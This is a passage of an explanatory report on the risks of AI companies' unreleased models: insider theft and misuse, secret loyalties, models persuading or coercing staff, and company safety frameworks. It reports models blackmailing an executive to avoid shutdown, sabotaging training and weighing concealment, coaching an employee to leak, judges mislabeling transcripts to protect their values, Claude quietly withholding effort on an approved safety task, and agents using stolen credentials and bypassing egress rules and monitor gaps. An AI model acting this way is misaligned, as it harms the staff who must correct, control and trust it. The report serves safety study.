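- central logs with automatic alerts for unusual activity.

Requiring a second approver is probably the most important of these safeguards against a lone thief, who would need either an accomplice or a convincing excuse. An excuse is not hard to find where people load checkpoints for ordinary work, so approval works best with a record of what the person did afterwards.

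### What the companies tightened

Anthropic cut standing access and blocked outgoing traffic by default as part of a security effort it began in April 2026. It also retired old shared services and made its internal programs verify one another's identity before communicating. Anthropic says it acted because Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and the number of its own agents was growing faster than its defences.

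Standing access is permission that is always on. An employee without it must request access each time, so fewer people could copy the weights on an impulse, and each request leaves a record. Blocking traffic by default complements a cap on transfer speed, because a thief must find or create a permitted route before the cap applies.

These changes make theft harder for everyone, including the people ASL-3 excludes. But an engineer who loses standing access and can still request it for an hour remains a sophisticated insider under the February definition. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it removed or whether it now expects to stop a determined thief with legitimate access.

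OpenAI, which has the same two-person rule for weights, made a similar change earlier. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had begun blocking outside connections unless someone had specifically approved them. In the Hugging Face incident a year later, the agents got past such a rule by using a service that had permission to reach the internet. An employee who wanted to move data out could look for the same kind of exception, and would know much more about the network at the start than the agents did.

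Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to state its goals. The 2025 version of its safety framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. RAND's levels start to cover insiders at level 3, so the framework recommends protection against them mainly for models that are useful for building other models. This seems too narrow, because a stolen model that was good only at hacking could also do a great deal of damage.

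### Misuse without theft

These controls do little to stop an insider who misuses the model on the company's own systems instead of stealing it. The answers to a thousand harmful questions take up less space than a photograph, and they leave the company through the same channels as ordinary work.

Companies defend against misuse with some combination of refusals, filters and logs, but often relax these for their own staff. Anthropic's February report says that the company's monitoring for misuse such as bioweapons development covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally". Anthropic's security team also watches company servers and laptops for malicious insiders, but this is better at catching someone who breaks into a system than someone who sends a harmful request to a model they are allowed to use.

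An employee might use a model to commit fraud, stalk someone or sell secrets, as employees have sometimes done with other powerful tools. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a larger worry, that an insider could use a model to seize political power.

They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers to seize a country, and that a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group would no longer need their consent. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a few senior staff, or heads of government who control an AI project.

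#### Exclusive access

Insiders could misuse a company's best models by keeping them to themselves. The company's leaders, for example, could use a huge number of copies for hacking, planning and persuasion while everyone else had weaker models or none. Unlike employees, the copies would not resign or talk to journalists, and a helpful-only version would not refuse the leaders' requests.

This risk depends mostly on how far ahead the unreleased model is. By one outside estimate, Anthropic's internal models were about three months ahead of its public ones during most of 2026, and several companies were close competitors. A lead of that size is valuable in business but probably far too small to help anyone overpower a government. The risk would be greater if AI research began to speed itself up and one company got years ahead, which is the situation Davidson and his co-authors describe.

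The models of early 2026 also lacked some of the abilities needed for a coup, which takes a great deal of strategy and stealth. METR found them much weaker at both than at engineering. Later models are stronger, so this finding may not hold for long.

#### Secret loyalties

The other route is through the models the company releases. An insider with control over training could teach a model to serve a particular person when it had the chance and otherwise behave normally. The model would pass its tests, and customers, other companies and government offices would adopt it. If it then helped train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on through the training data or code it wrote. A few insiders could gain influence this way in places they had no access to themselves.

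The first step is technically possible, at least in a crude form. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. But responding to one fixed trigger is much simpler than acting on a loyalty that requires judgement about someone's interests, and such a loyalty would be harder to install and to test for.

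Finding a hidden aim is also possible. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The teams knew there was something to find, which real auditors would not know. The result is more encouraging for a company that wants to check its own models than for everyone else, because the people with the access needed to find a secret loyalty are colleagues of the people who could have planted it.

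### Have insiders misused a model in this way?

The closest public cases involve xAI's Grok, a model already in public use. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's system prompt so that it would ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the employee had not asked anyone first. In May, someone got around the company's review process and made another unauthorised change, after which Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

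One person could evidently alter what a widely used model told the public without changing its weights. But users noticed both changes quickly, because a system prompt that affects every user is hard to hide. A loyalty trained into the weights, with a rare trigger, would not be this easy to notice.

There is no comparable public case of insiders using an unreleased model to gain power, or of a secret loyalty in a frontier model. This is some evidence that such misuse is not already common, as is Anthropic's review of its contractor traffic, which found no clearly concerning misuse in a very large number of conversations. The lack of public cases is much weaker evidence against the argument made by Davidson and his co-authors, because they were mostly writing about models more capable than those that existed in 2025, and because secret loyalties are designed to go undetected. Their argument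 is best read as a reason to set up controls before the models are strong enough to need them, when the controls are easy to adopt and the people who must accept them have little to lose.

### Limits on helpful-only models and reports on insiders

The obvious first step is to restrict access to helpful-only models. Evaluators need them, but most other employees can do their work with a version that refuses, and refusals are one of the few obstacles to misuse by someone who already has an account. A company could limit helpful-only versions to named projects, end access when the project ends, and have someone outside the team read a sample of the logs. It could also apply these rules to its executives, whom Davidson and his co-authors worry about most and whom junior employees are least likely to challenge.

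*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats insiders as a separate threat that companies should cover when they report on the risks of internal use. It proposes indicators for this threat, intended mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

Confidentiality makes sense for some of this information. A public list of who can reach the weights and which systems lack monitoring would help a thief. Other figures seem harmless. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that 40 people can use a helpful-only model rather than 400, but the public could learn a good deal from that number about how carefully the company treats the model.

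### What tight controls cost

Anthropic's security effort shows how much staff time security can take. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. A few months of this is expensive for a company racing its competitors, but less expensive than losing a model that cost far more to build.

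The lasting drawback of these controls is that they slow research. A scientist who has to wait for a colleague's approval before loading a checkpoint will run fewer experiments, including safety experiments. Restricting who can use a model at all would do more harm, because Anthropic discovered the worst faults in Mythos Preview through broad use by staff. Companies can avoid much of this harm by strictly controlling who can copy the weights while letting more staff use the model with logging. Presumably, very few of the people who found those faults needed to read the weights.

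Tight controls can also make it harder for employees to raise concerns, because a rule against sharing confidential information can apply to someone who warns outsiders about a dangerous model as easily as to someone who sells its design. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the company had given him a warning for sending its board a memo about weak security, and had later fired him over a planning document he shared with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason for his firing.

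Some of these controls hinder dissent much more than others. A cap on outgoing data blocks a 2-terabyte file but not a two-page memo, so it has almost no effect on dissent. Monitoring employees' documents and messages might have caught Ding sooner, but managers would also see who has been talking to a regulator.

An insider-threat programme normally reports to the company's leaders. If those leaders are misusing the model, the engineers who run it are the employees best placed to notice, and a programme that makes them afraid to speak up would remove the main check on the leaders. A company that tightens its security therefore needs a protected way for staff to report concerns to someone its executives do not control.

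## Can a model influence the staff who work with it?

Every safeguard on an unreleased model depends at some point on a person's judgement. Someone approves a request for the weights, responds to an alert or decides that the test results are good enough. A model that could influence these people might gain access or avoid scrutiny without breaking through any technical barrier. There are four main ways this could happen:

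- The model persuades staff to give it more access or fewer restrictions.
- Staff grow attached to the model and take its side.
- The model coerces someone, for example by threatening to reveal a secret.
- The model slants the analysis that staff rely on when they judge it or another model.

No public case shows an unreleased model deliberately swaying staff towards harm. The strongest evidence that one could do so is for slanted analysis, because companies already ask models to review safety evidence and some of those reviews have been flawed.

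### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s, some people argued that a developer could safely study a dangerous AI by keeping it on a sealed computer and communicating with it only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thought such an AI would talk somebody into letting it out. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against people who were sure they would refuse.

The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could reject any argument for any reason. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

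The games suggest that people who feel certain they would refuse can be wrong, even when the person persuading them is an ordinary human. They show little about how this happens, because the players kept the conversations private. There were also only five volunteers, and a gatekeeper who gave in released nothing dangerous.

AI companies have given agents their engineers' permissions because it was convenient, without any model having to argue for them. The premise of the games, by contrast, was that developers would keep an AI confined unless it persuaded someone to release it.

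### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether LaMDA, a language model not yet available to the public, produced discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation, he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings. Its responses included the claim that it was afraid of being turned off.

Lemoine put his case to Google executives in April 2022, and they rejected it. He looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and published a transcript of their conversations. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July.

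Lemoine, whose job was to test the unreleased LaMDA model, took its side against Google and disclosed confidential material. The case is relevant whether or not he was right about LaMDA's feelings. But there is no evidence that LaMDA was trying to recruit him. It had learned to continue conversations plausibly, and near the start of the published transcript he told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model that follows a user's lead can produce a very moving answer to a remark like that.

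Lemoine was also one of many people at Google who used the model, and the others did not share his conviction. Their doubts kept it from changing what Google did.

Later evidence on attachment comes from customers and volunteers. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot daily for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though lonely people may have used it more. In August of that year, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost something like a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. Users' attachment to a model therefore changed a company's decision about it, though no one showed that the model had tried to bring this about.

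### What persuasion experiments have found

In the largest experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The model they had optimised most heavily for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

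Models are less persuasive to people who already have firm views. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

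People lose nothing by changing an opinion, so an experiment with money at stake is more relevant to decisions at work. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, describes one with 1,242 people. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus, tried to steer them. When the persuader pushed wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and humans lowered it by about 8. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people got used to its style.

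These studies disagree about whether a model is more persuasive when it knows about the person. In a 2025 experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat human debaters in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner, but only when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little to persuasiveness. Neither study gave a model nearly as much information about a person as an assistant has about an engineer after six months of shared projects.

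In 2026, Google DeepMind published experiments on harmful manipulation involving about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The company's model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when researchers told it to manipulate them. But success in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, such as health. An AI company therefore can't learn much from a test on voters about how well its own engineers would resist manipulation.

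### From strangers to trained staff

These experiments may overstate the risk to staff. Most participants had no expertise in the subject and no colleagues to consult, and shifting 10 points on an opinion scale is a much smaller step than handing over a password. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so the results measure how well a model can persuade people, not how often it would try without being told to.

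The experiments could also understate the risk. People trust an assistant that has been right hundreds of times more than they trust a stranger, and they may stop checking its work. The assistant may also be able to predict which arguments will convince a particular user. An average effect is the wrong measure if persuading one person is enough.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading any given employee to approve a dangerous request. If *n* employees can approve it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 86% for 2,000 employees and about 4% for 40. These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps to limit how many people can approve a risky request, even if each of them is hard to persuade.

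Requiring two people to approve helps further. The chance of persuading both would be one in a million if they decided independently, but they usually don't. The second person is likely to trust a colleague who has already been convinced, and may be asking the same model for advice.

### Attempts to persuade simulated colleagues

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways that models might work against the people they serve. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and told its managers, who eventually ordered it to drop the matter.

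After the fictional launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was frightened but sympathetic. Atlas gave her a link to the evidence, told her which ways of reaching outsiders were still open to a human, and noted that her question would fit into an ongoing discussion in a channel shared with other companies. It helped her word the post to look like an ordinary question about methods. It also warned her that she could lose her job and said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower.

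Atlas was right about the safety result, which makes its conduct easier to sympathise with, but a model that had misread the evidence could use the same tactics just as sincerely. Another AI model played Jenny, so the experiment can't show whether a real employee would have agreed. The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching, but they did count direct leaks of information, and no model leaked directly in more than 3 of 20 runs.

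In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of a training run it objected to. When a colleague caught it, the model reasoned that a full confession would trigger an investigation and freeze the project. Staff would have reason to welcome such a confession, and by acting on it they would serve the model's goal.

Outside simulations, the closest cases involve people or agents who were not the company's staff. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 tried to win over the maintainer of a software project by inventing several people, but the maintainer refused. Greenblatt reports that some agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as recruiters, pressing other agents, which had little budget left, to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. The recruiters argued that hundreds of others would benefit. Models can evidently use moral pressure without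 a researcher scripting it, at least on each other.

### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes the best-known experiment on coercion. The experiment put a model in charge of email at a fictional company and gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair, and that he planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The model could send emails without anyone's approval.

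The researchers tested 16 models from several companies and ran the main version of the scenario 100 times on each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only replacement or only a conflict of goals, but not when they faced neither. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

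The scenario can be criticised as contrived. The researchers had deliberately removed gentler ways for the model to protect its goal, and had placed the secret a few emails away from the threat. A model trained on many stories might simply have continued a familiar plot. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with early studies of ape language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

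In a version where Opus 4 had to state whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts partly against the idea that the models were only playing along with a test, but it is a correlation, and whatever led the model to one conclusion may also have affected its behaviour. The percentages are best read as evidence that these models would use coercion under extreme conditions. They are very little help in estimating how often an employee would meet those conditions.

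Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 0% of runs, but Lynch and colleagues note that the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test, though 7% is still far below the earlier 96%.

One well-publicised case of coercion has occurred outside the laboratory. In early 2026, a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him to change his mind. It ran on OpenClaw, a publicly available scaffold, and had no role inside an AI company. But an internal agent that can read staff email and post messages would have more material for such an attack.

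### Models that judge other models

A model can also influence staff who rely on it to tell them what happened, even if it never argues with them or threatens them. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to monitor other Claude models. According to thezvi, it also has Claude Mythos review every reinforcement learning environment for signs that the task might teach a model to seek power. People then see only what the reviewing model selects to pass on.

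Lynch and colleagues tested whether a model would judge honestly when it disliked the consequences. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with political surveillance. They then asked another model to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In the main version, the prompt stated that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to behave as Sonnet had. In a reversed version, the prompt said this about transcripts labelled "compliant".

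| What the judge was told | Wrong labels, Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label will train refusals away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label will train refusals away | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| The correct label will train refusals away, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The correct label will train refusals away, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

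The transcripts were the same in each version, so the large drop from the first row to the second shows that the stated consequence changed the answers. Some judges wrote that the consequence was their reason. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave few wrong labels mainly because it usually refused to give any, whereas Opus 4.8 usually gave the correct label.

Judges from other companies made far fewer errors in the main version, between 1% and 14%. This does not show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to prioritize and had stated the consequence in the prompt. A company can reduce the problem by leaving out the consequence and defining its labels carefully, though a model may still infer what the labels are for.

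There is less evidence of simple favouritism. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card, describes a test of whether Claude models gave transcripts higher scores when told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised theirs by less than 0.2 points out of 10. A model may therefore grade related models fairly in general and still protect a particular behaviour that it values.

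A milder but real case occurred during safety research at Anthropic. For a controlled experiment, the company asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff learned of these partial refusals only three days later, when someone read its notebook. thezvi finds the reluctance understandable, given how dangerous the task could be, and objects mainly to Claude not telling staff. During those three days, the researchers could have mistaken Claude's unwillingness for evidence that no better methods existed.

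#### METR's reviewers of the Hugging Face attack

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Greenblatt reports that these reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second reviewer to check the account, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message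 board had approved it.

The investigators had no specific evidence that either reviewer had played down the behaviour on purpose, and they never caught one lying, but they could not rule out that it was deliberate. Poor judgement is a sufficient explanation, since the same reviewers made plenty of ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart. However, an honest reviewer with a sympathetic bias can mislead staff as badly as a dishonest one, and asking a second copy of the same model is a weak check on either kind of reviewer.

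A better check would be to plant known faults in the evidence and see whether the reviewer reports them. Staff could also have a model from another company read a sample of the same transcripts, since it is less likely to share the first reviewer's biases.

#### Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Before publishing its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 first noted its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and then called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, according to The Next Web.

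It also made three criticisms. It found one part of the draft more reassuring than the full record supported. It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into that data. And it objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, instead of publishing a less detailed account. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them.

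The Mythos 5 report also disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating to "low". Anthropic kept that higher rating in its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1.

All three criticisms in the review made the Claude models look less safe, which is some evidence that Mythos 5 wasn't trying to make them look safe. Staff can check the criticisms against the record, so they are useful whatever the model's motives. The general praise deserves much less weight. A model trying to earn trust would also admit its conflict of interest and make a few fair criticisms, and readers outside the company can't see the documents that would distinguish such a model from an honest one.

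### Would a company notice?

The lack of a documented case is only modest reassurance, because companies have mostly built their monitoring to catch harmful actions. Anthropic's monitors skip any step in which the model doesn't use a tool, except for tiny random samples, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous. thezvi infers that nobody would normally look at a model's attempts to persuade its user. This seems to be a real gap, since a model can write a persuasive message without using a tool.

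Even with the full conversation, a reviewer would struggle to tell manipulation from good advice. For example, an assistant that recommends turning off a slow security check may be right. Investigators check the model's written reasoning for signs of intent, but Anthropic accidentally trained on that reasoning, which makes it weaker evidence. The company estimates that the error affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5.

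Staff decisions would be easier to monitor. If employees grant exceptions more often after discussing them with a model, a company could find this in its access records without knowing what the model intended.

### How frameworks treat persuasion

In its first safety framework, in December 2023, OpenAI named persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous ability it would track. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated several later models, including GPT-4.5, medium risk for persuasion.

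OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. These measures mainly address how customers use a released model, so they offer little protection to an employee working with an unreleased one.

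OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Political persuasion probably fails the last requirement, because opinions change gradually and opponents can respond. Persuading one engineer to release a dangerous model might meet it, but the harm would then come from what the model did after its release.

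The framework still covers parts of the problem under other names. Among the areas OpenAI lists for further research, long-range autonomy includes tricking people when a plan requires it, and undermining safeguards includes deception and collusion with the models that oversee a system. If a model reaches a high level in a tracked category such as hacking, OpenAI has to account for these abilities in its safeguards. These provisions cover deception of reviewers better than they cover an agent that persuades reviewers of something false without intending to deceive them.

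Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. The level covers people using a model to manipulate others, so it too fits a propaganda campaign better than an assistant influencing a user who is grateful for its help.

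The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to always assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers. An executive who decides whether to deploy a model seems to qualify, though the Code does not mention a developer's own staff.

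Anthropic comes closest to naming the problem. In April 2026, its threat model for Mythos Preview included the possibility that a model would manipulate an organisation's decision-making. The August Risk Report lists eight specific routes to catastrophe, but the only one about swaying decisions concerns major governments. In that analysis, a model that talked Anthropic's own staff into a bad decision would appear only as a step towards one of the other routes.

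## What do company frameworks require before staff use a new model?

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of ability requires. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The early frameworks mostly set conditions for releasing a model. Rules about letting staff use it came later and are less specific. Companies now describe some of the tests they run before giving staff access to a model, but they rarely say which results would make them withhold it.

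### How five companies compare

Google DeepMind extended its framework to some internal use in September 2025. Before a release, it already reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now also reviews one before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds for AI research ability. This makes sense because a model that speeds up AI research does so mostly inside the company.

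Meta's 2025 framework restricts a model to a core research team if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. The restriction lasts until Meta has reduced the risk. If the model would make possible an attack that nothing else could, Meta stops development. As written, these rules limit ordinary employees' access to dangerous models more strictly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's do. But they cover few dangers, and would not apply to an agent that deletes colleagues' work or switches off a monitoring system.

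xAI's framework of August 2025 sets pass marks for deployment. For example, a model must lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. It has no separate rules for use by staff.

| Company | Before wide use by staff | What would block it | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment review (24 hours for Mythos Preview) | No fixed result; a judgement about possible damage | Senior staff, advised by a review team | Risk Reports that include internal models |
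| OpenAI | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model | Critical ability without adequate safeguards, or a failed safety review | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Findings at release; some incident reports |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case review, if the model is advanced at AI research | An inadequate safety case | Internal safety councils | Safety reports at release |
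| Meta | Assessment of cyber, chemical and biological risk | High risk limits use to a core team; critical risk stops development | Senior leaders | Framework and release documents |
| xAI | No separate test | No separate rule | No separate process | Model cards at release |

The table compares published rules, but a company may do more than it has promised. Anthropic, for example, tested Mythos Preview in ways its framework did not specify in advance.

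### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card confirms that the company held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide use by staff, its first such review. Anthropic wanted to check the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, because the company was worried that the model might damage internal systems.

A one-day review is long enough to find a plainly unsafe model. If Mythos Preview had sabotaged one task in fifty, or had readily pursued its own goals when given the chance, a dozen quick assessments would probably have shown it. The review found nothing like that, and on this point it seems to have been right.

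The review could barely test very long sessions, since none of its own could last more than a day. Rare behaviour is also hard to find in that time. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its sessions, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the fraction is 1 in 100,000 and the reviewers run 5,000 sessions, they have about a 5% chance of seeing the behaviour. If staff then run 500,000 sessions over the next few weeks, the chance that it occurs at least once is more than 99%.

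These numbers are invented, but they show why extending the review would have helped only a little. Doubling the number of sessions would raise the reviewers' chance of seeing the behaviour from about 5% to just under 10%. If they ran 5,000 sessions and never saw it, they could be 95% confident only that it occurred in fewer than about 1 session in 1,700. That might be good enough for a chatbot, but it is much less reassuring for an agent that hundreds of engineers will use all day with their own permissions.

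The review therefore works best as the first of several checks. A company can open the model to a small group, watch for problems, and widen access if none appear. Anthropic did something similar with Model 2 and has since added a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each way its models might cause a catastrophe, the company explains what the models can do, which safeguards it has, and how much risk remains. The reports cover important internal models as well as public ones, which is why outsiders know about Model 2.

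A Risk Report covers the whole company at intervals, so it is not a test that each model must pass before staff can use it. Staff can use a new model for months before a report covers it.

The reports have a different advantage, which is that they examine the safeguards themselves. A test of one model would not have revealed that Anthropic had accidentally switched off the biological-weapons filters for its contractors, because the fault was in the company's systems and affected every model the contractors used. Because Anthropic had published a rating, it also had something specific to correct when it discovered the fault.

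A report due in three months, though, does little to protect an employee who is about to start using a new model. That protection depends mainly on the review beforehand, and Anthropic has not published a minimum length for the review or a list of tests it must include.

### Why OpenAI separates High from Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, has more explicit thresholds. It defines two levels for each of the three areas of ability it tracks: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

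A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In biology, this means it could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model is at the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. In hacking, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person's help.

A model rated High needs safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. During development, it needs only appropriate security controls, such as protection for its weights. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

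The difference comes from how each kind of harm would happen. At the High level, the danger comes mostly from the number of people who can use the model. Among millions of customers, a few may want to make a weapon, whereas a company's staff are a much smaller group whose identities the company knows. Before release, the danger would spread mainly through theft, so the framework requires security measures.

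OpenAI's description of a model at the Critical level for hacking includes a catastrophe caused by one person acting alone, and attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model at the Critical level for self-improvement could speed up AI research so much that the company's oversight no longer kept up, even if no customer ever used the model.

The framework makes one exception for internal use. If a model is rated High in hacking, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because the model might get around the sandboxes and monitors that the company relies on to control every other risk.

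This is a sensible exception, but it doesn't cover the kind of use that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had treated its models as High in hacking since February 2026. The research model that did most of the damage was in a test and used by only a few employees. That is hardly a large-scale deployment, but a few employees can still run a very large number of agents.

The rule for self-improvement is weaker still. A model at the High level has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework requires only security controls for such a model, although almost all of its risk would arise inside the company. OpenAI describes this level as a milestone by which it must have made progress on safety research and security. That is a reasonable milestone, but it sets no limits on what staff may do with the model.

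### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai about these rules.

Three companies chose an answer when asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One had finished the tests before deployment, and another had finished them afterwards. The third had finished only the tests on hacking, scheming, and how well a model understands its own situation before deployment.

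The companies also differed on how much testing they required for internal deployment. One had no formal risk management requirements, while another required the same effort as for an external release. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework and repeated that Critical models would need extra safeguards during development. It said it had no such models and expected to update the framework before reaching that level.

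Two companies chose safeguards from the institute's list. Both restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and limited how long they had access. One also had filters against misuse, and the other logged everything staff typed and the model produced, keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Neither selected live monitoring or analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity. OpenAI referred back to its framework, and another company wrote that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

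The companies described their own practices, and their answers are now at least a year old. They still show how much the leading companies differed, from having no formal requirements to treating internal use as seriously as a public launch.

### Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's rule for Critical models first applied in August 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

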